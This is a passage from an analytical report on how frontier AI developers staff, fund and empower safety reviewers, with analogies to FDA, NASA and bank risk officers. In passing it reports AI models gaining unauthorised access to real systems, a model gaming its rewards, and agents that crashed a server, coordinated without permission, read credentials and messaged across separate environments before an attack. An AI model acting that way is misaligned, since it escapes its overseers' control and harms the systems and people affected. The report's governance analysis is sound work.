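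Individual companies can also differ from the average. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a scorecard from a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. Experience matters too. Fortune (2024) named eight researchers, including the co-founder John Schulman, among those who had left OpenAI as its safety staff shrank that year. A company that replaced all eight with recruits would have the same headcount but know much less about its own systems. Anyone judging a team should ask how many full-time reviewers it has, how many of them have worked on at least two earlier releases, and how many left in the past year.

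Companies can also lend staff. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes a company-wide effort to strengthen defences, which the security team began in early April 2026. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, some researchers left model training to work on safeguards, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

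A condition for ending the loan is better than a date, because staff cannot simply wait for it to pass. Pausing features was also important, because otherwise the engineers would have faced the same product deadlines with fewer colleagues. But Anthropic later disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests in an outside company's environment, and conceded that its containment and monitoring work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties. Borrowed engineers can quickly fix weaknesses that someone has already listed, but finding others is usually a job for permanent staff who know where to look.

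### Automated review at Meta

A developer short of reviewers can also automate some of their work. NPR reported in May 2025 that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its reviews of the privacy and social risks of product changes. Previously, human reviewers had to approve each change. Under the new process, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an immediate decision from an AI system, with a list of requirements to meet before launch. Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and would keep people for new and complex ones, but NPR had seen internal documents in which Meta considered automating reviews in sensitive areas such as AI safety and risks to young people.

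In October 2025, Business Insider reported that Meta was cutting jobs in its risk organisation, and that an internal memo attributed the cuts to the move from manual to automated review. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute moved Meta up from sixth to fourth place in its ranking, noting a more detailed safety framework, but recommended that Meta establish ways to audit whether it follows the framework. The ranking contains little evidence about whether the automated reviews catch as many problems as human reviewers did.

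Automation is reasonable for minor changes, such as a button's colour, and it frees people for harder cases. The weak point is the questionnaire, because product teams have an interest in the answers, and a team that has misunderstood its own feature will describe it wrongly in good faith. The system may then approve the feature based on a wrong description.

A company can estimate how often an AI system wrongly approves changes, at low cost, by having human reviewers repeat a random sample of its reviews. Suppose the system approves 900 changes a year and reviewers secretly repeat 60 of those reviews in full. If they find no mistakes, the company can be about 95% confident that the system wrongly approves fewer than 5% of changes. That is good enough for minor product changes, but it would still allow up to 45 bad approvals a year, which is far too many if any of them could involve a dangerous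 capability. The company should wait for these results before it cuts the reviewers, because otherwise nobody will be left to do the checking.

### Shortened testing at OpenAI

OpenAI's critics have complained most often about time. In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that the company had squeezed GPT-4o's safety tests into a single week that spring to meet a launch date. Employees said that OpenAI had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to release. A spokeswoman said that the company had not cut corners, though it recognised that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

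In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days for testing that had once taken months. OpenAI had allowed about six months for GPT-4, and one of that model's testers said some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. For o3, a reasoning model, some testers had less than a week. OpenAI responded that automation had made its tests more efficient and that it had tested its models thoroughly for catastrophic risks. Johannes Heidecke, then its head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

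Both sides may be partly right. Automated tests run much faster than human testers, and a longer test is not always better. But automation speeds up the search for faults that testers already know how to describe. The GPT-4 tester's two months went on discovering what to look for, and adding computing power does not reliably shorten that work. To justify a shorter test, a company should show that it finds as many planted faults as the longer one did, including some of a kind the automated tests were not built to detect.

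By August 2026, OpenAI had begun to allow open-ended pauses, at least during training. Amelia Glaese, its vice-president of research and safety, told reporters that during that summer's pauses staff could not proceed until their work met the new requirements, for "as long as it takes", according to Business Today. Anthropic discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview in February 2026 after the model showed signs of gaming its rewards. In its filing for a stock market listing, the company also disclosed that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns.

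These decisions show that a developer can accept delay when an alarming result or a public incident justifies it. They are weaker evidence that ordinary reviews now get enough time, because OpenAI's framework still sets no minimum time for them.

### Why a busy team is a slow team

Reviews can be late even when a team has, on paper, enough people for its work. The simplest model of a queue shows why. If a review takes five working days on average, the average time from a product team's request to the reviewers' answer is:

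5 / (1 − load)

The load is the share of the team's time that reviews take up. The next table assumes a year of 250 working days.

| Load | Reviews a year | Days waiting to start | Days from request to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 | 5 | 10 |
| 80% | 40 | 20 | 25 |
| 90% | 45 | 45 | 50 |
| 95% | 47.5 | 95 | 100 |

Raising the load from 80% to 95% adds only seven or eight reviews a year, but the average answer takes four times as long. The team has idle days at every load in the table. It still falls behind because it cannot use idle days in March for a review that arrives in June, and when two requests arrive in the same week, somebody always has to wait.

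The model assumes that the team handles one review at a time in order of arrival, that requests come at random, that no product team gives up or jumps the queue, and that review lengths vary widely around the five-day average. If every review took exactly five days, the waiting time would halve, and the average total time at 95% load would be 52.5 days. Real launches often cause longer waits than random requests would, because several teams may aim for the same conference. The averages also describe the long run. At 95% load, a queue could take years to reach its long-run average length, so a new team may seem to be coping for quite a while.

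If two teams can each do any review and share a single queue, average turnaround at 80% load falls from 25 days to about 14, even with twice as many requests. This is a good reason to train biology and cybersecurity testers to cover some of each other's work, although much of it is too specialised to share.

Overloaded reviewers often avoid a long queue by doing less work on each release. At 95% load, cutting each review from five days to four reduces the load to 76% and the average delay from 100 days to about 17. An executive would see the shorter delay but not the testing that was dropped to achieve it. Steady turnaround times therefore do not prove that a team has enough staff. If the number of releases rises and the hours spent on each one fall, the reviewers are probably keeping up by being less thorough.

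The formula breaks down once requests arrive faster than a team can handle them, and the queue then grows without limit. Something like this happened at Anthropic in spring 2026. The company reviews its reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which it trains models, because a badly designed one can teach a model to cheat. Anthropic says staff were producing environments faster than its systems could vet them, and a person had to judge each one that the automated checks flagged. In April the company froze all changes to these environments for about a month and rebuilt the review process. It flagged problems in over 10% of the environments in use and reinstated those only after repairs. It also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

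A company would do better to plan for a load of about 70–80% and treat two months above 85% as a reason to hire or slow releases. Reviewers can use the spare time to repair test suites, try out new attacks and train their replacements, and drop all three when an urgent review comes in. Repenning and Sterman saw companies sacrifice these activities first, so managers also need to check that reviewers return to them afterwards.

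### Drug-review fees and deadlines

US drug regulation has tested what happens when reviewers get more money and less time to decide. In the late 1980s, drug companies and patients complained that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took too long to approve new medicines. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let the agency charge companies fees to hire more reviewers. In return, the FDA agreed to act on most standard applications within 12 months, later reduced to ten, and on most priority applications within six. It could meet these targets by refusing applications as well as by approving them.

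The median approval time for standard new drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001, according to the US General Accounting Office's *Effect of User Fees on Drug Approval Times, Withdrawals, and Other Agency Activities* (2002). The same report found that safety withdrawals rose only slightly, from about 3.1% of the drugs approved in the eight years before user fees to 3.5% in the eight years after. *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) estimated that earlier access to medicines saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that drugs later withdrawn caused the loss of at most about 56,000.

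The deadlines seem to do more harm than the fees. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found that approvals piled up in the weeks before the deadline. Compared with drugs approved at other times, those approved in the last two months before the deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of getting a new warning of the most serious kind. If 2% of other drugs were withdrawn, for example, the first figure would mean that about 10% of the deadline drugs were withdrawn.

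Withdrawals are rare, so the estimate is very imprecise (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 27.8). FDA officials disputed the finding in the same journal, arguing that the data contained errors. Carpenter and colleagues reanalysed corrected data and maintained that the main pattern held. A larger study, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012), again linked approvals just before a deadline with more safety problems. Records from the FDA's advisory committees suggested that deadlines cut short the discussion at the end of a review.

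Another possible explanation is that reviewers approve the clearly good drugs early and argue over the doubtful ones until the deadline, so those approved near the deadline would have been riskier anyway. That would explain some of the difference, perhaps a lot of it. But then reviewers would have to decide by the deadline on the very cases where more time would help most.

Release reviewers face the same danger, with shorter deadlines. The drug results support giving them more staff and avoiding any deadline by which someone has to approve. It is still sensible to require an answer within a fixed number of working days, as long as reviewers can answer "not yet" and a missed deadline never counts as approval. The FDA can extend its deadline when a company submits major new evidence late in the review. An AI company could similarly give reviewers some extra time whenever engineers change the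 model or a safeguard. Auditors can look for the pattern that Carpenter found by checking whether models approved on the last permitted day have more problems after release.

### Four ways to fund a team

Fees like the FDA's are one way to pay for review. An AI company might instead give the team a yearly grant from the product budget, a fixed share of research spending, or a sum that the board sets and managers cannot change. Suppose each of these four methods gives a review team $30 million this year. Next year, the company's research spending rises from $500 million to $2 billion, its releases increase from ten to twenty, and its product budgets fall by 10%.

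| Method | This year | Next year | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly grant from the product budget | $30 million | $27 million | Product managers can punish unwelcome findings |
| Fixed share of research spending (6%) | $30 million | $120 million | Staff relabel other work as safety |
| Charge per release ($3 million) | $30 million | $60 million | Product teams combine or disguise releases |
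| Sum ring-fenced by the board | $30 million | $30 million | The sum falls behind growth |

A fourfold rise is plausible. Anthropic's spending on computing power has been growing at that rate, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, and its spending on computing and infrastructure reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

The grant is the simplest way to fund the team and the worst, because the managers whose launches the team delays also decide whether it can hire next year. Reviewers can understand this even if no manager mentions it. A grant might be tolerable in a small company with a single budget, if the chief executive rather than the product head approved the amount.

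A safety budget set as a fixed share of research spending grows as that spending grows. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. That is more than five times the share of research computing power that Anthropic reported for July, although the two definitions differ. The proposal also covers much more than release review, including research on what goes on inside a model. No evidence shows that a third is the right share, and a review team that suddenly received that much could not spend it well. The proposal is best understood as a claim that safety research deserves effort comparable to capability research.

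Any fixed safety share gives people a reason to relabel other work as safety. For example, a team that makes a model follow instructions better has improved the product and, arguably, its safety, so its work could carry either label. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every computing job with its purpose, user and model, then publish the split between capability work and the rest. They concede that a company determined to cheat could defeat their basic method, but estimate that stronger audits could limit the error to about 6%. An error of that size would matter little for a promise of one third, but it could exceed a safety share as small as Anthropic's. Auditing is probably easier inside a company, where the auditor can ask staff what a job was for.

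The company also has to decide where to get the computing power for safety research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses a mathematical model to compare taking it from customers with taking it from capability research. In the model, taking it from customers doesn't change when new capabilities arrive. Taking it from capability research delays them, which gives safety researchers more time but makes customers wait longer for better services. Taking it from customers does less harm when finishing the new technology would greatly increase what they receive. Otherwise, under the model, the company should draw on both.

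Gan calculates that extra safety work at customers' expense, concentrated early, would reduce the chance of disaster from 75% at full speed to 51%, or from 25% to 14%. These figures depend on assumptions about how quickly safety research produces results, which nobody knows, so they are no guide to the actual risk. A more useful finding for setting budgets is that a developer loses little by committing to a constant share in advance, even before anyone knows how well the research will work. The exception is safety work that also advances capability, so the definition of safety work is again the most important part of the promise.

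Charging product teams for each release gives the review team more money when there is more to review. The company should collect the charge whatever the verdict and base it on the model's risk, because a charge based on the length of the review would lead product teams to press for short reviews. But a review team funded this way depends on a steady supply of releases and may be reluctant to upset the product teams that provide them. The FDA has reduced a similar dependence on new drug applications. Since 2017, the law has required about 80% of its drug-review fees to come from annual charges on approved products and only 20% from new applications. The law also makes the fees conditional on a minimum level of ordinary government funding, so that politicians cannot use the fees as an excuse to cut that funding.

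A ring-fenced sum gives the best protection from product managers. NASA, for example, pays for its engineering authority separately from the projects that authority oversees. But a fixed sum doesn't grow with an AI company's spending. If research spending quadruples in a year and the sum stays the same, the team's share falls from 6% to 1.5% without anyone deciding to cut it.

For most developers, combining a guaranteed minimum with a charge on each release seems best. The board could reserve a minimum number of reviewers, chip-hours and working days for each review, and raise the chip-hours each quarter in line with the computing power used for research. Setting the minimum in dollars alone would be a mistake, because the team could have the money but no chips available. The release charge could then pay for extra testers at busy times. Managers could add to the minimum, but only the board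 could reduce it, and it would have to record why.

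## Giving reviewers the authority to stop a release

Even if a review team has enough money, computing power, staff and time to correctly conclude that a model should not be released, the company can still release it. Stop authority is the power to hold a training run or release until a stated condition is met. A company can grant this power in one sentence of a policy, but whether reviewers can use it in a real launch depends on what happens when people disagree and whether those who want the launch can remove the person blocking it.

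### One disagreement under four designs

Suppose a model is due out in five days. Reviewers find that a filter meant to block help with biological weapons catches 97% of test attacks in English but only 70% of the same attacks in Portuguese. Engineers need three weeks to fix it. The head of product argues that nobody has tried such an attack in Portuguese, that a rival will launch next week, and that the company can fix the filter after release.

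| Design | If reviewers object | If reviewers have not answered | Who can overrule them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | The launch can go ahead | The launch can go ahead | Chief executive |
| Advice with escalation to the board | The board can stop the launch | The launch can go ahead | Board |
| Two signatures | The launch waits | The launch waits | Board |
| Veto | The launch stops | The launch can go ahead | Nobody, or only the board |

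If reviewers can only advise, the head of review writes a memo and the chief executive decides. The launch probably goes ahead, because delaying it would certainly lose time, say three weeks, while the harm might never happen. If someone later exploits a flaw the memo described, the chief executive is formally responsible, but everyone can claim that the warning was unclear if the memo was full of caveats. Reviewers may respond by making every memo sound alarming, until executives stop believing them. Advisory review does let one accountable person decide quickly, and it lets reviewers share a half-formed doubt without holding up a launch, but it works about as well as the chief executive's judgement.

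With a right of escalation, the head of review can take the dispute to the board. If the launch doesn't wait for the directors to meet, the chief executive can win by being unavailable for five days. If it does wait, part-time directors spend an hour listening to two experts disagree about filter statistics, and they will be tempted to side with the chief executive they appointed. The directors also share the blame for what follows. An appeal goes over the head of review's boss, whose support she will need for next year's budget, so she will save appeals for the worst cases, and a filter that is weak in one language may not seem bad enough. The main benefit is probably indirect, because a chief executive who expects questions from directors has a reason to compromise before anyone appeals.

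Under a two-signature rule, the head of product and the head of review must both sign the release. The head of review can block it by withholding her signature, without having to persuade anyone, so the head of product has to offer concessions. For example, they might agree to launch on time but block detailed biology questions in every language except English until the new filter passes its tests. Both of them are accountable for the result. The weakness of this rule is that all the pressure falls on one person, and if she gives in, the company can say publicly that its safety team approved the model.

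A head of review with a veto can stop a launch even when the chief executive has decided to go ahead, which is the case for giving her one. But she has to step forward and use it. If she blocks a model and a rival then takes customers, colleagues will blame her for a definite loss, and nobody will see the harm she may have prevented. If she lets the model go and somebody misuses it, the head of product can point out that she could have stopped it. She may therefore reserve the veto for catastrophes and let through a model with a 70% catch rate.

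One reviewer can stop a launch under either of the last two designs. A veto requires the reviewer to confront the product team, whereas under a two-signature rule the team must get the reviewer's approval before launching.

### The burden of proof, and what silence means

Suppose that waiting for the repair costs $30 million in lost revenue and removes the risk of an incident that would do $1 billion of harm. The delay is worthwhile if the risk is above 3%. A company that launches unless reviewers show that harm is more likely than not would launch even at a 40% risk, accepting an expected loss of $400 million to save $30 million. If the product team instead had to prove that nothing could go wrong, the company could make the opposite error and spend $30 million to remove a 0.1% risk, which is an expected loss of $1 million.

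The people who want to launch should therefore carry the burden of proof, but the company should give them an achievable standard, in writing, before anyone sees the results. For the filter, the standard might be a catch rate of at least 95% in each of the 20 languages that customers use most. The head of product would then know months ahead that the filter had to meet it in Portuguese, and the argument five days before launch would be about whether to make an exception.

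In the weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, by contrast, OpenAI's staff seem to have worked as if they had to justify stopping an evaluation. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by advocacy groups that criticised OpenAI's corporate restructuring, has pieced together the sequence from the company's disclosures. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity by AI agents to a cybersecurity evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the evaluations three days later, shortly before the attack. The warnings look clearer now than they did then, but the staff apparently had the power to stop and thought they needed a stronger reason to use it. OpenAI later shifted the burden to those who wanted to continue by telling staff to pause if they could not quickly rule out a serious alert.

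Because reviews run late, it matters whether a launch goes ahead or waits when reviewers have not responded. In a hypothetical set of 100 releases, ten have a serious fault. Reviewers finish 80 of the reviews on time, and they catch 60% of the faults in the models they review. If unreviewed models can launch, two faults reach customers in the 20 late models and reviewers miss 3.2 of the other eight, for a total of 5.2. If launches must wait for review, four faults reach customers, but 20 launches are delayed. This assumes that late reviews are no more likely than others to involve a faulty model. In practice, the complicated models probably take longest to review. If half the faults were in the late group, seven would reach customers when unreviewed models can launch, and still four when launches must wait.

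When a release can't proceed without a reviewer's approval, an absent or stubborn reviewer can hold up everyone. A company can reduce these delays by naming a deputy who must answer when the reviewer doesn't, so that the decision passes to another reviewer instead of the product team.

For most releases, it seems best to require two signatures and to stop the release if either is missing, as long as only the board can break a deadlock. If the chief executive can break it, a reviewer's refusal to sign is only advice. A veto suits a board committee better than an employee, since directors don't depend on the chief executive for promotion. Any reviewer should also be able to halt a release briefly, perhaps for 48 hours, without first having to convince anyone else.

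### What makes the power real

The first thing to check is whom the head of safety reports to, because every manager between her and the board can settle a dispute without the directors hearing about it. If three managers each settle half of the disputes that reach them and pass on the rest, the directors hear about one in eight. The managers may settle most of them sensibly, but the directors can't tell. US rules for large bank holding companies require the chief risk officer to report both to the chief executive and to the board's risk committee. That seems a good model for an AI company, because the head of safety needs the chief executive's help every week and the board's only occasionally.

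The power to appoint and remove reviewers matters at least as much. At Lehman Brothers, the chief risk officer, Madelyn Antoncic, resisted the aggressive growth that preceded the bank's collapse in 2008. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011) found that Lehman sidelined her and moved her to a job dealing with regulators. The EU banking directive that governs the pay of control staff also bars a bank from removing its head of risk without the prior approval of the board in its supervisory role, and it requires that the head of risk be able to go to the board directly.

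An AI company that copies the rule should count a transfer, a reorganisation or the loss of most of the team as a removal, because each has the same effect as a dismissal. Short terms are a subtler problem. Members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) serve for a year and top management can remove them at any time, so a member who delays a launch may need the same executives to reappoint them months later. A single term of three or four years, which management can neither renew nor cut short, would remove that worry.

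Access to the board works best when it is routine. If the head of safety meets the directors only when something is wrong, asking for a meeting amounts to an accusation. Regular sessions without other executives let her raise small concerns, and help directors learn what a typical concern sounds like before they have to judge a serious one.

When the company overrules its reviewers, it should record the objection in the reviewers' own words, the decision, the reason for it, the name of the person who made it, and the evidence that would reverse it. One page is enough. One purpose of the record is to make it uncomfortable to overrule reviewers without a good reason. If the records show no overrulings in two years, executives may have always listened or reviewers may have stopped objecting, so the records have to be read alongside a list of objections.

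If product engineers can release a model to customers with their own passwords, a veto works only if the engineers choose to obey it. The company can instead configure its release system to refuse any model without a digital approval that only the review team can issue. Training runs could likewise stop at each checkpoint until a reviewer renews permission. One person should be able to stop a run or release, but starting one should require two, since a mistaken halt usually does less harm than a mistaken release. The company should also rehearse a halt on a working day, without warning the people who run the system.

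The models themselves may be able to interfere with these controls. According to Not For Private Gain, the agents involved in the Hugging Face attack also gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's internal systems and read hundreds of stored credentials. So OpenAI has to keep its Control Room on systems that no model under test can reach.

### NASA's technical authority

NASA is the best-documented case of an organisation that gave its safety staff a formal position but little else. After the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, the agency created a headquarters safety office. In January 2003, insulating foam struck the left wing of the shuttle Columbia during launch. Engineers asked three times for pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers did not pursue the requests. Columbia broke apart on its return on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts.

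The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that engineers, who would normally have asked managers to show that the shuttle was safe, instead had to show that it was unsafe. They could not do so without pictures that managers had declined to get. The safety staff at the key meetings were mostly passive. They depended on the shuttle programme for money and had little capacity to do their own analysis, so they could either accept the programme's conclusions or argue with people who knew more than they did. Managers were also under pressure to meet a February 2004 space station deadline, and some had a screensaver that counted down to it.

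The board recommended an independent engineering authority that would set the shuttle's technical standards and be the only body able to grant exceptions to them. It would also decide which events counted as anomalies and independently verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or programme cost. The board drew partly on the US Navy's submarine and nuclear reactor programmes, where a separate technical organisation had long held this kind of power.

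NASA first made its chief engineer the independent authority and had him delegate power over particular systems to named engineers. Within about two years it replaced this with a wider arrangement, still in place, that runs through the engineering departments of its centres. Separate lines of authority now cover engineering, safety, and crew health. A chief engineer works alongside each programme but answers to the engineering line, and NASA pays for the post outside the programme's budget. Programme managers still run their programmes, but they need the relevant authority's formal agreement when a decision leaves a safety risk. Either side can take a dispute up its own chain as far as NASA's administrator. This is close to the two-signature design, with the administrator able to break a deadlock. Because the administrator also answers for the schedule, NASA stopped somewhat short of what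 the board had asked for.

The system faced a hard test in June 2006, before the second shuttle flight after the accident. Some foam on the fuel tank could still break off and destroy the shuttle. The chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the chief of safety, Bryan O'Connor, both went on record as "no-go". The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them and publicly took responsibility. They did not appeal, because the crew could shelter in the space station if the shuttle was damaged. The flight launched on 4 July and returned safely. That doesn't prove Griffin was right, since a bad decision can turn out well. But everyone knew who had objected and why, and who had made the decision. This would have been hard to work out from the meetings about Columbia's wing.

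The shuttle's 22 flights after Columbia without losing a crew are only weak evidence that the reviewers' new authority made it safer. NASA had lost two shuttles in its first 113 flights, and at that rate the chance of 22 safe flights in a row is (111/113)²², or about 68%. NASA had also flown 87 missions safely between the two accidents, under the arrangements that the board condemned. After 2003 it redesigned parts of the tank and inspected each shuttle in orbit, and either change could have mattered more than the new authority. The better argument for the authority is that it changed what happened in review meetings.

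### Risk officers at banks

In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2013) scored the standing of risk functions at just over 70 large US bank holding companies from 1995 to 2010. The measures included whether the bank had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was among its five best-paid executives, how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how often the board's risk committee met.

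During the financial crisis, banks that had scored higher beforehand had fewer bad loans, better returns, and lower tail risk (smaller losses on their shares' worst days). Over the full period, banks with a higher score in one year tended to have lower tail risk the next. Ellul and Yerramilli also compared each bank with itself over time, so a lasting difference between banks, such as a cautious founder's influence, cannot explain the whole result. But the result could still reflect a change within a bank, such as a new chief executive who both promoted the risk officer and sold the riskiest assets.

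In *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis*, Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) studied reporting lines at 372 US banks, although they had details of the risk officer's position for only some of them. Banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board had less negative share returns, and better returns on equity, in 2007–2008 than banks whose officer reported to the chief executive or somebody else. Conventional measures of good governance, including board independence, mostly had no clear relationship with performance, and some had a negative one. Independent directors may be of little help if nobody tells them about problems.

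Neither study can show that giving a risk officer a direct line to the board makes a bank safer, because a board that wants to hear about risk is more likely both to set up such a line and to turn down a dangerous strategy. All the banks went through the crisis at the same time, so it was in effect a single test, and a feature that helped when house prices fell might not help in a different crisis. Both studies also rely heavily on returns to shareholders, whereas most of the harm from a frontier model could fall on other people. Ellul and Yerramilli's index combines pay, rank and committee activity, so it cannot show someone designing a team which of them matters. Still, the results fit what happened at Lehman and NASA, and AI companies have no comparable data of their own. Since a direct line to the board costs very little, this evidence is a reasonable basis for choosing one.

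### A separate team, or safety staff within research

OpenAI reorganised its safety staff in the summer of 2026. On 10 July, days before the attack on Hugging Face, Wired reported that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety, was leaving. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), an internal memo put one executive, Amelia Glaese, in charge of both research and safety, and OpenAI defended the change as a way to integrate the two more closely. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, described Glaese's post as new. Saachi Jain took over from Heidecke, initially as interim head, and reported to Glaese.

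In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team had assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026) relayed the report's description of the change. Adnkronos added, in the Italian article *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*, that the team's leader, Dylan Scandinaro, had come from Anthropic in February and would now work on AI systems that improve themselves.

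OpenAI denied the report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told several outlets, including ETV Bharat (*OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026). The company said its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story. The two sides disagree about whether what remains is a team, but they agree that senior staff in existing teams now own the separate subjects, as Constantin (2026) pointed out in an update to *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*.

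The disagreement is partly about a name, and it goes back to at least April 2025. That month, Obsolete, a newsletter on AI and politics, reported that an OpenAI spokesperson had described preparedness work as already spread across several teams, with all governance under the SAG. It also reported that two heads of Preparedness had left the post within a year and that the company had publicly announced neither departure. Aleksander Mądry moved to research on reasoning in July 2024. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, chose to return to hands-on engineering about eight months later. Scandinaro then held the job for roughly six months. None of these moves was necessarily a punishment, but a head of safety who stays less than a year will see few releases from start to finish and will have little time to build the standing needed to make an unpopular objection.

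There is a good case for placing safety staff within research. They see a model while it is still in training, when a problem may be easier to fix, and researchers are more likely to take advice from someone who has recently helped them. Some safeguards, such as training a model not to deceive its users, are themselves research. A separate team can end up like NASA's safety office, receiving finished analyses that it lacks the knowledge to question. OpenAI's record under the new structure also supports the case. Within about ten weeks of the reorganisation, the company had paused training more than once and cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, although the attack on Hugging Face would have made it more cautious under any structure.

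One argument for a separate team is that an executive who runs both research and safety has divided loyalties, and can settle a dispute between the two before the chief executive hears of it. A second is that no single team now has the overall picture, as Constantin observed. The attack on Hugging Face involved strong hacking skills, agents that coordinated without permission, and monitors that were not running. A cybersecurity lead, a self-improvement lead and an infrastructure team could each have regarded it as mainly someone else's problem. One former employee told Obsolete that safety work at OpenAI was so divided that "I could never really tell what we had promised".

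A company can use different reporting lines for different safety staff. The people who build safeguards and run tests can sit with researchers. A smaller group that judges their evidence should report to someone outside research, and should include someone whose job is to assess all the risks together. NASA's chief engineers have a similar arrangement, since they work alongside a programme without belonging to it. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) formally fills the reviewing role, although some of its members may run units that want the launch.

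OpenAI could clear up some of the confusion by keeping its documents consistent with its current structure. The *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 lists a Head of Preparedness, separately from the Head of Safety Systems, among the people who can propose changes to it. After Scandinaro's move, outsiders could not tell who the Head of Preparedness was.

### How independent is the Safety and Security Committee?

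The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) sits above all these teams. It began in May 2024 with Altman and several senior employees among its members. By September, Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, had become its chair and Altman had left. A spokesperson declined to tell Obsolete why Altman left.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee gained much stronger powers when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation in October 2025. A nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls that company. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) set out the terms on which the state would not object to the change. The committee belongs to the nonprofit, and a contract must give it an effective right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security. It can require safeguards or halt a release, even if the model is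 below every risk threshold. When the company's directors decide on safety and security, they may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' interests.

In the terms used above, the SSC has both a second signature and a veto. The *Preparedness Framework*, which predates the agreement by six months, mentions only the committee's right to review decisions and demand reports, so anyone judging OpenAI by the framework alone would underestimate the committee's authority. But the approval contract is not public, so outsiders don't know which actions count as "safety and security", or whether a release can proceed while the committee is still deliberating.

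Some evidence suggests that the SSC uses its powers. Kolter testified in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, had caused other delays by asking for more data, and had met no pushback. But nobody has disclosed which models the two requests concerned, how long the delays lasted or what they cost, and a company may not push back when a committee asks for little.

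The SSC's membership was harder to defend. Until September 2026, Kolter was the only director of the nonprofit who did not also sit on the company's board, so every other member of the SSC had duties to both the nonprofit and the company. The two directors who joined in July also served on both boards, and Not For Private Gain noted that they each run a company that is a significant OpenAI customer. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) records that Delaware, the other state that reviewed the deal, set a matching condition requiring at least two nonprofit directors, including the chair of the SSC, to be off the company's board within a year.

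On 9 September, about seven weeks before the deadline, Paul Christiano wrote that he was joining. The OpenAI Foundation announced that he would serve on its board and on the SSC, and would attend the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. He would also remain a senior technical adviser at the US government's centre for AI standards, where he would stay out of all matters involving OpenAI and all evaluations of models. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, contributed to the now standard technique of training models on human feedback, and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit.

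In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, but stressed that these figures expressed his beliefs and did not come from a precise model. He described joining the board as neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and thought that outsiders should judge every developer by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

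The appointment met the condition as written and improved the committee. Christiano can tell what is missing from a Safeguards Report, which few directors of any company could do. He has also publicly committed to the view that developers should slow down when necessary, so people would notice if he approved a release he seemed to doubt. A sceptic could fairly object that he is a former employee who is hopeful about his new colleagues, and that he is one member among several. But nearly everyone who knows enough to challenge a frontier developer has worked for one, or closely with one.

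The committee's weakest point is now probably its access to information. The California agreement entitles the committee's chair to attend every meeting of the company's board and to receive whatever the board regularly gets, plus anything else the board is given about safety and security. But it gives him no separate way to learn what executives don't tell the directors. In May 2026, OpenAI staff noticed that agents in supposedly separate environments were exchanging messages, but did not understand what this meant. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee heard about this, or about the earlier containment failures, before the attack in July. OpenAI later put the committee in charge of overseeing its investigation.

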